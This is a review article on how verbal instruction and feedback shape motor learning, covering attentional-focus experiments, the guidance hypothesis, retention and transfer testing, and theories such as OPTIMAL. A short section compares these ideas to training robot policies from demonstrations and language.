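# How verbal instruction changes motor learning: evidence from sport and rehabilitation, and what it suggests for robots and software agents

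## What the studies manipulate and what they measure

Motor learning is the lasting improvement in skilled movement that comes from practice or experience. A golfer rebuilding a swing and a patient relearning to walk after a stroke are both doing it, usually with someone there to instruct them. Coaches, physiotherapists, music teachers and physical education teachers choose what to say about a movement and when to say it. Researchers in sport and rehabilitation have tested whether words should direct attention to the body or to what the movement achieves, how often learners should hear how an attempt went, and whether learners come to depend on the help so much that they do badly once it stops. Engineers who train robots on recorded examples and written instructions now face a similar problem.

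### Ways of teaching a movement

Instruction comes before a movement and feedback comes after it, but feedback can also work as instruction. In *Valid knowledge of performance provided by a motion capturing system*, Künzell, Knoblich and Stippler (2025) point out that a coach who reports that a throw fell 10 cm short has more or less told the thrower to add 10 cm next time.

Learners get some feedback through their own senses, as when they see the ball miss or feel a foot slip. Augmented feedback is feedback added by an outside source, such as a coach's remark, a video replay or a score on a screen. The relative feedback frequency is the percentage of attempts that are followed by augmented feedback. If a learner makes 50 throws and hears a score after 25 of them, it is 50 per cent.

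Augmented feedback can describe the outcome of a movement, such as where the golf ball stopped, or the movement itself, such as how far the hips extended. Researchers call the first knowledge of results and the second knowledge of performance. Both examples come from *Motor learning in golf* (Barzyk and Gruber, 2024), a review of 52 randomized trials. The distinction affects how well laboratory findings apply outside the laboratory. "You fell" is accurate knowledge of results, but a skier can't use it without knowing the cause, and finding the cause takes an expert. Experts also word their diagnoses differently. When Künzell and colleagues asked two university teachers for the main fault in one student's shot put, one wrote that the pelvis was not upright when the student reached the power position (the stance just before the throw), and the other that there was no proper power position.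 It is hard to say whether those are the same diagnosis, and the researchers declined to judge. Outcome scores avoid these problems, so experimenters mostly study knowledge of results, while coaches mostly give knowledge of performance.

A demonstration is a performance of the task that the learner watches. Physical guidance directs or restricts the learner's movement, as when a therapist moves a patient's arm along the right path or a harness restrains a cricketer's bowling action. Barzyk and Gruber classify guidance as augmented feedback, but it arguably belongs in a separate category because it prevents errors, whereas feedback tells the learner about them.

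### Internal and external focus

An internal focus is attention to one's own body movements, and an external focus is attention to their intended effect. In golf putting, "swing your arms smoothly back and through" invites an internal focus, while "swing the putter smoothly back and through" invites an external one. Both instructions describe the same stroke. *Comparison of internal vs. external vs. holistic attentional focus in golf putting* makes the same distinction, treating attention to the arms, wrists and shoulders as internal and attention to the putter and the ball's path as external.

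Other pairs of instructions differ in more than one way. *An analysis of teachers' instructions and feedback at a contemporary dance university* contrasts "stretch your arm as far as possible" with "stretch as if trying to touch the wall". The second wording directs attention outward, but it also gives the dancer a target and something to imagine. If it worked better, an experimenter could not be sure which change was responsible.

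An external focus can be near the body, such as on the putter head, or further away, such as on the hole. In *Every story has two sides*, Gottwald, Davies and Owen (2023) review evidence that the better distance depends on the performer's skill and on the task. They also describe a holistic focus, on the general feel of the movement, which may suit tasks such as floor gymnastics where there is no ball or club to attend to. Experimenters control only the instructions, and learners may attend to something else. Gottwald and colleagues report that in elite golf, the focus coaches advocated did not consistently match the focus players adopted.

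### Why a practice score is not a measure of learning

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use "performance" for the temporary fluctuations that an observer can measure during or immediately after practice, and "learning" for the relatively permanent change that supports later use of the skill. Observers see only performance and must infer learning from it. They infer wrongly when the practice conditions raise scores only while those conditions are in place.

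In an invented example, two groups practise sliding a disc towards a line that a screen hides from them. Group A hears the size and direction of the error after every slide, and group B hears it after every third slide. The next day, both groups slide the disc again with no feedback.

| Invented data: mean error in cm | Practice, with feedback | One day later, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (feedback after every slide) | 10 | 20 |
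| Group B (feedback after every third slide) | 14 | 15 |

Group A is ahead by 4 cm during practice but behind by 5 cm a day later. One plausible explanation is that group A's score of 10 depended partly on the person announcing the errors. Learners in that group corrected each attempt using information they had not had to produce themselves, and without the announcements the corrections stopped. Group B had to judge most attempts by feel, which made them less accurate during practice, but they could still judge by feel the next day.

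If testing had stopped at the last practice trial, a researcher would have concluded that feedback after every attempt works better, and a coach who believed this would have adopted the schedule that led to worse performance later.

In the example, though, a night passed and the feedback also stopped between practice and test, so group A may have become dependent on the feedback or may simply have forgotten more. A withdrawal test can separate these explanations by removing the help to show what the learner can do without it. Ten attempts without feedback at the end of the first session would be enough. An error close to 20 at that point would suggest guidance dependence, which means that performance is good while help is present but falls when it is removed. The guidance hypothesis, a prominent theory of feedback, predicts this. An error of 10 that rose to 20 overnight would suggest forgetting.

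Real experiments produce reversals too. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1979 study by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order. One group finished all 18 trials of one pattern before starting the next. The other group did the same 54 trials in an unpredictable order. The first group moved faster during practice. Ten minutes later, and again ten days later, the second group was faster overall, and its advantage was largest when the test was in random order.

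Physical guidance has produced the same pattern. In a 1968 experiment by Baker, people who were physically guided while they practised tracking a target with a joystick scored higher than the unguided group in training but lower six weeks later, when they did no better than people who had only watched. Practice scores can also underestimate learning. In a ladder-climbing experiment, a tired group that got little rest climbed fewer rungs in training than a rested group but had caught up by the later test.

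### What each test can answer

Acquisition is the practice phase, in which learners receive the instruction or feedback under study. Acquisition scores show whether the help works while it is present. They are a suitable measure if the help will always be there, as with a permanent cockpit display, but not if learners will later have to perform without it, as players do when their coach stays on the touchline.

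A retention test repeats the practised task later, usually after a day or more, without the help given during practice. The delay lets tiredness and other temporary effects wear off. Studies differ on how long it should be. *Rowing Simulator Modulates Water Density to Foster Motor Learning* treats a same-day test as short-term retention and reserves "long-term" for tests at least 24 hours after training. Hegi, Heitz and Kredel (2023), in *Sensor-based augmented visual feedback for coordination training in healthy adults*, counted a result as a training effect only if every group was tested without the feedback. If the feedback is still on, a good score may reflect the display rather than a change in the person.

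A transfer test changes the task or the conditions. *Parameters and Measures in Assessment of Motor Learning in Neurorehabilitation* describes studies that trained reaching movements and then tested circle drawing, which nobody had practised. The same test can be a retention test for one group and a transfer test for another. In a 1978 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork also cover, Kerr and Booth had some children toss beanbags at a target from 3 feet and others from 2 and 4 feet, then tested everyone from 3 feet. The children who had never thrown from 3 feet were more accurate.

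A dual-task test adds a second task, such as counting tones while putting, to measure how much conscious attention the skill still takes. If the movement is largely automatic, the counting should barely disrupt it. Kal, Winters and colleagues (2016), in *Is Implicit Motor Learning Preserved after Stroke?*, note that crossing a street safely is thought to require a walking speed above 0.7 metres per second, and that a simultaneous mental task can slow people with stroke well below that. A patient could therefore do well on a retention test in a quiet clinic corridor but walk too slowly to cross a street safely while talking to a friend.

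### Rules that a learner can state

Dual-task tests are of interest largely because of the contrast between explicit and implicit learning. Explicit learning produces rules or facts about the movement that the learner can state, while implicit learning improves the movement without producing such knowledge. In the classic laboratory case, people press buttons to match the positions of signals on a screen, which follow a repeating sequence they haven't been told about. With practice they respond faster to the sequence than to random positions, yet they cannot recall or recognise it.

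Kal and colleagues explain why explicit and implicit learners should perform differently under pressure. An explicit learner starts by holding rules in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep consciously in mind at once, and control becomes automatic only with long practice. An implicit learner largely skips the rule-based stage, so a second task that fills working memory should disturb the implicit learner less.

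Kleynen, Braun and colleagues (2014), in *Using a Delphi Technique to Seek Consensus Regarding Definitions, Descriptions and Classification*, polled researchers, therapists and coaches over successive rounds. Of the 44 who answered the second round, 95.5 per cent agreed with a definition of explicit motor learning based on verbal knowledge and working memory, and 88.6 per cent agreed with a definition of implicit motor learning. But the panel reached no consensus on which teaching strategies lead to which kind of learning.

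Analogy instruction, which replaces a list of movement rules with one image or comparison, is hard to classify as implicit or explicit. A table tennis player might be told to move the bat as though it were travelling up the side of a mountain. Researchers generally use analogies to encourage implicit learning, but the player can repeat the instruction and may also work out some rules from it. Researchers can find out only by asking learners afterwards what they know, and Kal and colleagues included in their review only studies that had made some check of this kind. Tone counting also needs careful reading because experimenters use it in two ways, during practice to keep learners too busy to form rules and at the test to see whether the movement still needs attention.

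### Putting results on one scale

Studies score performance in different units, such as centimetres for putting and seconds for walking, so reviewers compare them using an effect size, often g. This is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation (roughly, the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a correction for small samples, which otherwise make the difference look slightly too large.

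Suppose, to stay with the invented data, that each group had 20 people and that the standard deviation was 8 cm in both groups on both days. For the test a day later:

- uncorrected difference: (20 − 15) / 8 = 0.625
- usual correction for N people in total: 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), which for N = 40 is about 0.98
- g = 0.625 × 0.98 = 0.61, in favour of group B

The same calculation on the practice scores gives 4 / 8 × 0.98 = 0.49, in favour of group A. The two effects are sizeable and in opposite directions, though they come from the same 40 people. A reviewer who pooled such effects without noting which test each came from could get an average close to zero.

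He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback*, pooled 11 studies of AI systems that analyse students' movements and give feedback during practice. They found g = 1.484, meaning that students with the system scored on average about one and a half standard deviations above the comparison students. That is a very large effect for the field, but none of the pooled outcomes came from a delayed retention or transfer test, so He and colleagues do not infer durable learning. The results also varied so much that the predicted range for the effect in a new setting runs from −1.036 to 4.003, which includes harm. Publication bias, in which some results are more likely to be reported than others, may also distort any pooled g.

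### How a robot learns from demonstrations and language

A robot's policy is the part that learns. It is a function that turns the robot's observations, and any instruction, into actions. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Typically a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and action at each step. The training program then repeatedly gives the policy a recorded observation, compares its output with the person's action, and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the difference. To add language, engineers pair each demonstration with a sentence stating its goal, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes. The policy learns to predict actions from the images and the sentence together, so that a user can later tell the robot to "move the cup next to the laptop on the desk",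 an example from *VLAMotor* (2026). In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a policy, in slightly simplified form, as π(A | I, ℓ, q), which means a short run of actions A given the images I, the instruction ℓ and the robot's own state q. A vision-language-action model is a policy of this kind that engineers make by training a vision-language model further to output robot actions. The vision-language model has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. The term "vision-language-action model" dates from RT-2, a Google DeepMind model of 2023.

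The sentence about the cup describes an effect in the world and doesn't mention the arm, so its wording resembles an external focus, although nothing in the training procedure corresponds to a person's attention. Augmented feedback has no counterpart in plain imitation learning, because the policy makes no attempts of its own during training for anyone to comment on. The withdrawal test carries over more directly, because an engineer can blank out the sentence and watch what the robot does.

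## Theories of how words and feedback change a movement

In 1998 Wulf, Höß and Prinz asked some people on a ski simulator to concentrate on their feet and others on the simulator's wheels. Everyone practised the same movement, but the people who concentrated on the wheels learned it better. Psychologists have since proposed several explanations of why the instructions made a difference. The most influential theory of feedback dates from 1984 and concerns what happens when the feedback stops.

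Most of the explanations assume that an external focus usually helps. In *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, McKay, Corson and colleagues estimated that its average advantage on retention tests is only g = 0.15 after correction for publication bias, but found that the effect varied considerably between studies. A theory that predicts when the wording matters would therefore be more useful to a coach than one that predicts the same advantage everywhere.

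### Planning a movement by its effect

William James had the basic idea in the nineteenth century, when he wrote, "Think of your hand, and you will likely miss your aim" (quoted by Gottwald and colleagues). The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz later built a theory around it, called common coding. He proposed that perception and movement share one code, so the mental representation of an event, such as a ball dropping into a hole, also sets off the movement that produces the event. Conventional theories instead treat perception as the brain's input and movement as its output, with a translation step in between. Hommel and colleagues developed Prinz's idea further in 2001.

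If that is right, an instruction that names an effect leads the learner to imagine that effect, which directly triggers the movement. An instruction about the wrists names only part of the movement, so the learner has to work out the rest.

In Prinz's common coding theory, an action's effects are the sensory consequences a person expects from it, which can include the feeling of a bent elbow as well as the sight of a rolling ball. The theory does not imply that focusing on the ball works better than focusing on the elbow. Wulf and her co-authors added that claim when they used common coding to explain their ski-simulator results. A task in which an internal focus worked better would therefore count against their use of the theory, but probably not against the theory itself.

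### Interference with automatic control

Wulf, McNevin and Shea (2001) tested a more specific explanation, the constrained action hypothesis, in *The automaticity of complex motor skill learning as a function of attentional focus*. A person standing on a tilting board makes many quick corrections automatically. According to the hypothesis, someone told to "keep your feet level" tries to make those corrections deliberately. Deliberate control is slower and interferes with automatic control, so the joints stiffen, the muscles work harder than they need to and the board tilts more. The instruction "keep the markers level" gives the person a goal to pursue while the corrections stay automatic.

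Each link in this chain makes a prediction, which gives experimenters more to work with than common coding does:

- Conscious control should use up attention, so people who balance with an internal focus should be slower to press a button when a tone sounds.
- Electrical activity in the muscles should be higher with an internal focus, even when the movement achieves no more.
- Joints should compensate for one another less. A skilled darts player who releases the dart at a slightly wrong angle makes up for it with a change of speed, so the arm varies from throw to throw while the dart lands in much the same place. Conscious control should reduce that useful variation.
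- Effects far from the body should work better than near ones, because the learner can more easily tell them apart from the movement itself.

The hypothesis would be in trouble if an internal focus improved a movement without making it more effortful or more demanding of attention.

Wulf and Lewthwaite later suggested that mentioning a body part might be enough to do harm. On their account, as Wulf, Chiviacowsky and colleagues (2010) explain it in *Frequent External-Focus Feedback Enhances Motor Learning*, the mention turns learners' attention to themselves, they start to worry about how they are doing, and coping with the worry takes attention away from the task. They call the result "micro-choking". This mechanism differs from interference with automatic control. If worry is the cause, thinking about the legs while putting should do as much harm as thinking about the arms. A putting study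 by Pelleck and Passmore, described by Gottwald and colleagues, fits interference better, because attention to the upper body, which makes the stroke, did more damage.

### Confidence, choice and goal-action coupling

Wulf and Lewthwaite (2021) summarise OPTIMAL (Optimizing Performance Through Intrinsic Motivation and Attention for Learning), a broader theory they proposed in 2016 that adds motivation to attention. According to the theory, learners do better when they have some choice, expect to succeed and have an external focus. These conditions direct attention towards the goal of the task and away from the self, which strengthens "goal-action coupling", the link between what a person is trying to achieve and the movement the brain organises to achieve it. Performance improves, and success raises the learner's expectations, which improves performance further. Expecting success is also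 supposed to release dopamine, which helps the brain store the memory of the movement.

In OPTIMAL theory, feedback can help learning by building confidence as well as by giving information about errors. The theory therefore predicts better learning when a coach mentions only a learner's best throws, even though the learner hears less about errors. Choice allows a cleaner test because the information can be held constant. Experimenters let one learner decide when to hear feedback and give a partner feedback on the same trials, without the choice. If only the amount and timing of information mattered, there would be no obvious reason to expect a difference between them. OPTIMAL theory predicts that the learner with the choice will do better. It also predicts a benefit from trivial choices, such as the colour of the golf balls.

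It also predicts that conditions that improve performance will generally improve learning. This is hard to reconcile with Shea and Morgan's barrier-knocking experiment, in which the group that was slower in practice was faster ten days later. The prediction allows for exceptions, but a theory of learning should explain when they occur.

The middle of the chain is the hardest part to test. Measuring dopamine release requires a brain scan, and there is no agreed behavioural measure of goal-action coupling that is separate from performing well. Experimenters therefore mostly vary the conditions at the start of the chain and measure performance at the end. Gottwald and colleagues call the early results equivocal. In a long-jump experiment by Simpson and colleagues, an external focus raised confidence and effort, as the theory predicts, but adding conditions meant to raise expectations of success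 did not improve the jumps further. McKay and colleagues point to substantial reporting bias in the research on choice and expectations.

### Rules held in working memory

Since the early 1990s, Masters and his colleagues have argued that the more of a movement learners can put into words, the more likely they are to perform it badly under pressure. A golfer who learned from six rules about grip, stance and swing still knows them after the stroke has become automatic. When a putt will decide a match, the golfer goes back to those rules and tries to control the stroke one step at a time, which disrupts a movement that had become smooth. Masters calls this reinvestment. He advises giving few rules, or replacing them with an analogy, so that the learner has few rules to go back to.

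Reinvestment theory attributes the harm to knowing explicit rules, whereas the constrained action hypothesis attributes it to attention to the body. "Keep the club face square, take the club back low, stop it level with the ball" doesn't mention the body, so it should be fairly harmless according to the constrained action hypothesis. But it contains three rules, so reinvestment theory predicts trouble under pressure. A single remark about the left elbow reverses the predictions, since it gives the golfer little to reinvest but should disrupt automatic control immediately. Wulf and Lewthwaite, in line with their own theory, doubt that knowing about technique does any harm by itself, provided the learner is thinking about an effect when moving.

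Working memory could also explain the advantage of an external focus, without assuming shared codes. A golfer told to attend to the arms still watches where the ball goes, and so has two things to keep track of, while a golfer told to attend to the ball has only one. If that is the whole explanation, the advantage should disappear once both groups have the same amount to think about. If learners who could recite many rules performed as well under pressure as learners who could recite none, that would be evidence against reinvestment theory.

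### Instruction as a limit on the learner's search

Most of the theories so far assume that the brain prepares a movement and then carries it out. Researchers in ecological dynamics reject this. They argue that a movement takes shape as it is performed, from the state of the body, the demands of the task and the surroundings, which they call constraints. A footballer can complete a pass in heavy rain, on uneven ground, with a stiff leg and an opponent in the way, and probably had no plan stored for that combination. In this view, practice is a search for patterns of coordination that work under those constraints.

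An instruction adds another constraint on how a learner moves. "Reach for the wall" rules out some movements but lets the learner find a way to reach. "Raise the elbow, then straighten it" specifies much of the movement in advance, and that movement may not suit the learner's body.

Gottwald and colleagues have extended this into an account of attention, in which people can take in only so much information at once and words influence which information they take in. They compare learning to tuning a radio to the right station rather than rewriting a computer program. The best focus is therefore the one that matches the information guiding the task. Most of that information lies outside the body in a golf putt, but much of it comes from the muscles and joints when a gymnast holds a position, so an internal focus should work better for the gymnast.

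The account covers more cases than competing accounts, partly because its predictions are less specific. If researchers decide which information was relevant only after seeing which group did better, any result will fit. They therefore have to classify the task beforehand. The account would then fail if an external focus consistently worked better on tasks classified as guided by bodily sensation.

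### How feedback could create dependence

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in 1984 after reviewing experiments on knowledge of results. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) set it out for the US Army in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*. The hypothesis mattered to the Army because soldiers learn to shoot on ranges where they find out at once whether they have hit the target, but may later have to shoot through dust and smoke that hide the target.

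The volunteers had to move a slide along a track in a set time, such as exactly one second. According to the hypothesis, someone who hears the actual time after every attempt never learns what one second feels like, and so doesn't notice the movement drifting off target once the reports stop. Frequent feedback may also prompt learners to correct errors that were only chance variation, which keeps them from settling on a stable movement.

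The hypothesis predicts that less frequent feedback will worsen scores during practice but improve later scores without feedback. It also predicts that instant feedback will be harmful because it arrives before the learner can guess, and that help will do more harm to those who rely on it the more strongly it controls the movement. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, tested this by combining two forms of feedback with two frequencies. Lee, White and Carnahan, in *On the Role of Knowledge of Results in Motor Learning*, compared frequent guidance with frequent feedback about results.

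Schmidt and Shapiro's early results were mixed. Cutting feedback from every attempt to every third made no significant difference on tests without feedback. Giving the results in batches helped, but only on the test two days later. The groups performed similarly ten minutes after practice, which suggests forgetting at least as much as dependence on feedback, a possibility Schmidt and Shapiro raise. They also found that most of the volunteers who had not been asked to estimate their errors did so anyway, which makes the proposed mechanism hard to isolate.

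### A two-cue model of dependence

A small model, invented for illustration, shows how dependence could arise even in a learner who is trying to improve. Its numbers do not come from any experiment.

A learner has to produce a response of size 1 and has two cues to go on: the sensation of the movement, with weight s, and an external guide, such as a coach's prompt, with weight g. The response is s + g when the guide is present and s when it is absent. The error is 1 minus the response. After each attempt, every cue that was present changes its weight according to the same rule:

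- change in s = 0.2 × error
- change in g = 0.8 × error (only if the guide was present)

The guide has the higher learning rate on the assumption that a clear prompt is easier to use than a faint feeling. Both weights start at zero.

Suppose the guide is always present. The first attempt has an error of 1, so s rises to 0.2 and g to 0.8. These add up to 1, so the error is now zero and the weights stop changing. Smaller learning rates in the same proportion would reach the same weights more slowly. The learner performs perfectly with the guide, but without it the response drops to 0.2 instead of 1. The sensation was present throughout, and the learner could have learned to respond correctly from it alone, but the guide removed the error needed for that learning.

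Now suppose the guide is present only on every other attempt.

| Attempt | Guide | Response | Error | s afterwards | g afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | absent | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 3 | present | 1.16 | −0.16 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | absent | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 5 | present | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

On attempts without the guide, only the sensation can reduce the error, so its weight grows. When the guide returns, the two weights add up to more than 1, the learner overshoots, and the correction mainly reduces the guide's weight. If d is the gap between s and 1 after a guided attempt, the next unguided attempt removes 0.2d and the guided attempt after that adds back 0.04d, leaving 0.84d. Over repeated pairs of attempts, s therefore tends to 1 and g to 0. After 21 attempts s is about 0.86. Although this learner makes errors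 throughout practice and the constantly guided learner makes none after the first attempt, this learner does far better when the guide is removed.

The model's most serious limitation is that it assumes the learner finds out the true error on every attempt, even without the guide. This fits a golfer who hears a coach's prompt before the stroke and then sees where the ball stops. It does not fit the usual experiment on knowledge of results, where withholding the result also withholds the error. The learner would then have to estimate the error from feel, which the model does not include. The model also has no noise. If the sensation were unreliable, its weight would not reach 1, and the guide would rightly keep some influence. Nor does the model include forgetting, so it predicts the same result for a test after ten minutes as for one after two days. Finally, it treats "swing your arms" and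 "swing the club" as the same guide, although perhaps a prompt that drew attention to the sensation would raise the sensation's learning rate. If the two learning rates were swapped, a constantly guided learner would keep four fifths of the response.

### Where the theories conflict

Coaches need to know which theory is right when the theories give different advice for a task. For putting, nearly every theory recommends thinking about the ball or the target. In that case it is reasonable to hold a view that Gottwald and colleagues mention, that coaches need not care about the theories, since a person can build a garden shed equally well whether the earth is flat or round.

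For movements that depend on feeling where a limb is, the constrained action hypothesis and OPTIMAL theory predict that an external focus works better, while the ecological account predicts that an internal focus does. Gottwald and colleagues ran three studies in which people extended an arm or a leg, and made bodily sensation more important by removing vision or adding weight to the limb. People who attended to the limb were more accurate and used less muscle activity. This is good evidence because the experimenters changed which information mattered instead of deciding afterwards what had mattered. But the benefit appeared in planning the movement and not in controlling it, so the constrained action hypothesis, which concerns interference with control, may still hold in a narrower form. Its defenders could reply that if the goal is a straight arm, the arm is the intended effect, although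 the distinction between internal and external focus would then lose much of its meaning.

A study of Olympic weightlifters by Anderson and colleagues provides weaker support for the same account. The odds of being a high performer were 9.5 times higher for lifters with more than 281 hours of practice using an internal focus, but they were also 9.3 times higher for those with more than 346 hours using an external focus. Both kinds of focus may be useful, or the better lifters may simply have practised more.

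Beginners are another difficulty. If control becomes automatic only with long practice, an internal focus should do them little harm, because they have little automatic control to disrupt. Wulf and Lewthwaite (2010) argue instead that an external focus helps novices too and brings them to a higher level sooner. This makes sense for balancing, since even a first-timer has working reflexes, but it is less obvious for a weightlifting snatch.

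Gottwald and colleagues suggest a compromise in which beginners attend to a near effect, such as the motion of the bar, while they are still learning to coordinate the movement. Banks, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving the Centipede's Dilemma*, cite volleyball results consistent with this idea. Low-skilled players passed more accurately with a near focus, and skilled players with a far one. Their own kayaking results fit less well, because recreational paddlers were fastest when they thought about the finish, while trained racers were no faster with that focus than with no instruction. However, both groups were past the beginner stage, and the tests measured immediate speed, not learning.

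Wulf and colleagues disagree with the guidance hypothesis about why less frequent feedback can help learning. They argue that in most experiments on frequency, the feedback probably directed attention to the body, so more feedback meant more reminders to use a bad focus. Cutting feedback would then help by removing these reminders, rather than by making learners less dependent on feedback. They predicted that externally worded feedback would work best after every attempt. The guidance hypothesis predicts the reverse, because the wording does not change how much the feedback guides the learner. In their experiment on children's soccer throw-ins, the group that received external feedback after every throw showed the best form on transfer tests without feedback, but its lead on the retention tests was not significant.

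That result counts against a simple version of the guidance hypothesis, but rewording the feedback changed more than the direction of attention. "The back should be arched" became an instruction to produce a "C", which is an analogy, so Masters could also cite the result as support for his theory. The argument about reminders also does not easily explain Schmidt and Shapiro's results with batched feedback, which consisted of movement times on a graph and named no part of the body. Wulf and colleagues answer that any feedback is a judgement and may make learners self-conscious. But if a movement time alone can do that, the harm no longer depends on whether the words refer to the body.

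## Experiments on directing attention to the body or to the effect

Much of this dispute goes back to two experiments that Wulf, Höß and Prinz published in 1998. The instructions they compared differed only slightly, so the exact wording matters.

### Feet, wheels and markers

A ski simulator is a platform on wheels that runs along a bowed track against the pull of elastic bands. The learner stands on it and pushes it as far as possible to each side, up to 55 cm from the centre. None of the 33 people in the experiment had used one before. The experimenters told one group to "try to exert force on the outer foot", meaning the right foot while the platform moved right. A second group heard the same sentence with "wheels" in place of "foot". The wheels were directly under the feet. A third group heard nothing about where to focus. Hohagen and Immerz (2024) quote the wording of the instructions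 in *Focus of attention in musical learning and music performance*.

Everyone made eight 90-second attempts on each of two days, then six more on the third day without instructions or reminders. Winkelman's *The Benefits of an External Focus* reports that all three groups started at about 20 cm and that, after two days, the "wheels" group averaged 47 cm, the uninstructed group 41 cm and the "foot" group 35 cm. On the third day the "wheels" group still moved the platform significantly further than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Thinking about the wheels therefore helped, and thinking about the feet was apparently no better or worse than having no instruction. But with about eleven people in each group, an experiment can easily miss a real difference of 6 cm.

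Winkelman writes that a journal rejected the study and that one of its reviewers asked the researchers to repeat the result with a different task. They chose the stabilometer, a board that tilts left and right about a central axis, which the learner tries to hold level. This time they tested 16 people and had no uninstructed group. They told one group to focus on their feet and keep them at the same height, and the other to do the same with two pieces of red tape stuck to the board just in front of their feet. Everyone looked straight ahead, so the groups differed in what they thought about but not in what they saw. The groups did equally well for the first two days, with seven attempts a day. On the third day, without reminders, the tape group balanced better.

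### Moving the markers further away

McNevin, Shea and Wulf (2002), in *Increasing the distance of an external focus of attention enhances learning*, noticed that the advantage of an external focus had appeared at different times in different tasks. It appeared almost at once in golf, where the club head is far from the arms, at the end of the first day on the ski simulator, and not until the third day on the balance board, where the toes touched the markers. They suspected that the distance between the body and the focus of attention explained the difference, and tested this on the balance board with 40 students in four groups.

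One group focused on their feet and another on markers directly in front of their feet, 23 cm from the central axis. The "far-outside" group focused on markers 26 cm further out, and the "far-inside" group on markers next to the axis. The inside markers were included to test whether people learned more because they imagined a bigger error. When the board tilts by 3 degrees, a marker 23 cm from the axis rises or falls by about 1.2 cm and one 49 cm away by about 2.6 cm, while one beside the axis hardly moves. If the size of the imagined error mattered, the far-outside group should have done best and the far-inside group worst, but the two should have done equally well if distance from the feet mattered.

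The groups did not differ significantly during the two days of practice. On the third day, the average error, calculated so that large tilts count for more, was 3.20 degrees for the far-outside group, 3.08 for the far-inside group and 4.00 for the near group. The group that had focused on their feet did worse than the external-focus groups overall.

McNevin and her colleagues also measured how quickly the board moved back and forth. The average frequency was 0.25 with a focus on the feet, 0.33 with the near markers, and 0.47 and 0.46 with the far ones, so the far groups were making more frequent, smaller corrections. The researchers took this as a sign that reflexes were working undisturbed, as the constrained action hypothesis predicts. They acknowledge that the faster movement might equally be random noise, but point out that illness and ageing tend to make tremors slower and larger.

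The design was clever, but the evidence is weaker than the neat pattern suggests. Each group had only about ten people, and the test that found a difference between near and far did not correct for multiple comparisons. The far-inside group also tended to make smaller errors from the start, although the groups still differed after an adjustment for the first attempt.

Banks and colleagues found some independent support when they timed recreational kayakers over 75 m. The kayakers took 29.75 seconds when they focused on the finish, 30.95 with no instruction and 32.37 when they focused on the boat, so an external focus close to the body was worse than no instruction.

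### Golf and darts

Wulf, Lauterbach and Toole tested the comparison in golf in 1999. They taught pitch shots to people who had never played, telling some to focus on the pendulum-like motion of the club and others to focus on the movement of their arms. Wulf and Su (2007) report that the club group was considerably more accurate and was still more accurate on the retention test.

A few years later, another golf experiment, *Effects of focus of attention depend on golfers' skill*, found that highly skilled golfers did better with the external instruction, but low-skill golfers did better with the internal one. The difference appeared in how much their shots varied.

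These results can be reconciled because the instructions differed. The 1999 instruction described how the club should move, which is useful to someone who has never swung one. In the later experiment, the external instruction was to hit the ball as close to the target as possible. Beginners were presumably already trying to do that, and the instruction didn't explain how.

Darts has been studied more than most sports because the throw is simple and the error is easy to measure. Lohse, Sherwood and Healy (2010), in *How changing the focus of attention affects performance, kinematics, and electromyography*, also recorded the electrical activity of the arm muscles. With an external focus, people threw more accurately, took less time to prepare and used the triceps less. But the study had only 12 participants, and the difference in accuracy relied on a test for an effect in one direction only,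 which is easier to pass. *Focus and Flight*, a conference poster on a throwing task, also reports better accuracy with an external focus, but higher muscle activity than with an internal one. Lower muscle activity therefore can't fully explain the better accuracy.

*Effects of internal and external attentional focus on dart-throwing performance* (Feng, Shangguan and Zhu, 2026) reviewed 19 dart studies with 923 participants. Ten studies directly compared an internal focus (on the body) with an external focus (on the effect) during practice. Three favoured an external focus, four had mixed or borderline results and three found no difference. Three of the five retention comparisons also favoured an external focus. Three studies directly compared the two on a transfer test. Two found no difference. In the third, which moved the target further away, adults did better with an external focus and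 children with an internal one.

A learner who has thought about the dart for two days may well go on thinking about it in a retention test, even without instructions, so a good score could come from the person's focus during the test rather than from what they learned in practice. Two experiments in that review, with 40 and 48 novices, separated these effects by having some people switch focus between practice and test. At retention, people who used an external focus during the test threw more accurately, and the focus they had practised with made no detectable difference.

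If that holds for other tasks, part of what researchers have called a learning effect is a performance effect that lasts only as long as the learner uses the cue. A coach might not mind, since a player can also think about the target during a match. But it matters for the theories, because most of them were meant to explain learning.

### What changes in the muscles and joints

In *The influence of external and internal focus of attention instructions*, Hawkins, Alder and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 experiments that measured muscle activity or joint movement in 742 healthy adults under both kinds of instruction. In 33 of the experiments, the same people performed under every instruction, so the review mostly covers a cue's immediate effect on movement.

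Simple force tasks give the clearest results. Marchant and colleagues had people bend the elbow against a resistance. With an internal focus, people produced less force, yet their biceps were more active. Lohse and colleagues asked people to press down with one foot at 30 per cent of their maximum force. An internal focus made them less accurate and increased activity in the tibialis anterior, the shin muscle that pulls the foot up and so opposes the press. This is broadly what the constrained action hypothesis would predict.

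The pattern is less regular in other tasks. When Calatayud and colleagues fixed the speed of a bench press, the chest and triceps muscles were less active with an external focus, but the difference disappeared when people pushed the bar as fast as they could. In a bench-press experiment by Kristiansen and colleagues, muscle activity was similar under the two instructions, and the upper-body muscles were least active when people had no instruction. Ducharme and Wu found that an external focus reduced sideways sway on an uneven surface without changing the activity of any of five leg muscles.

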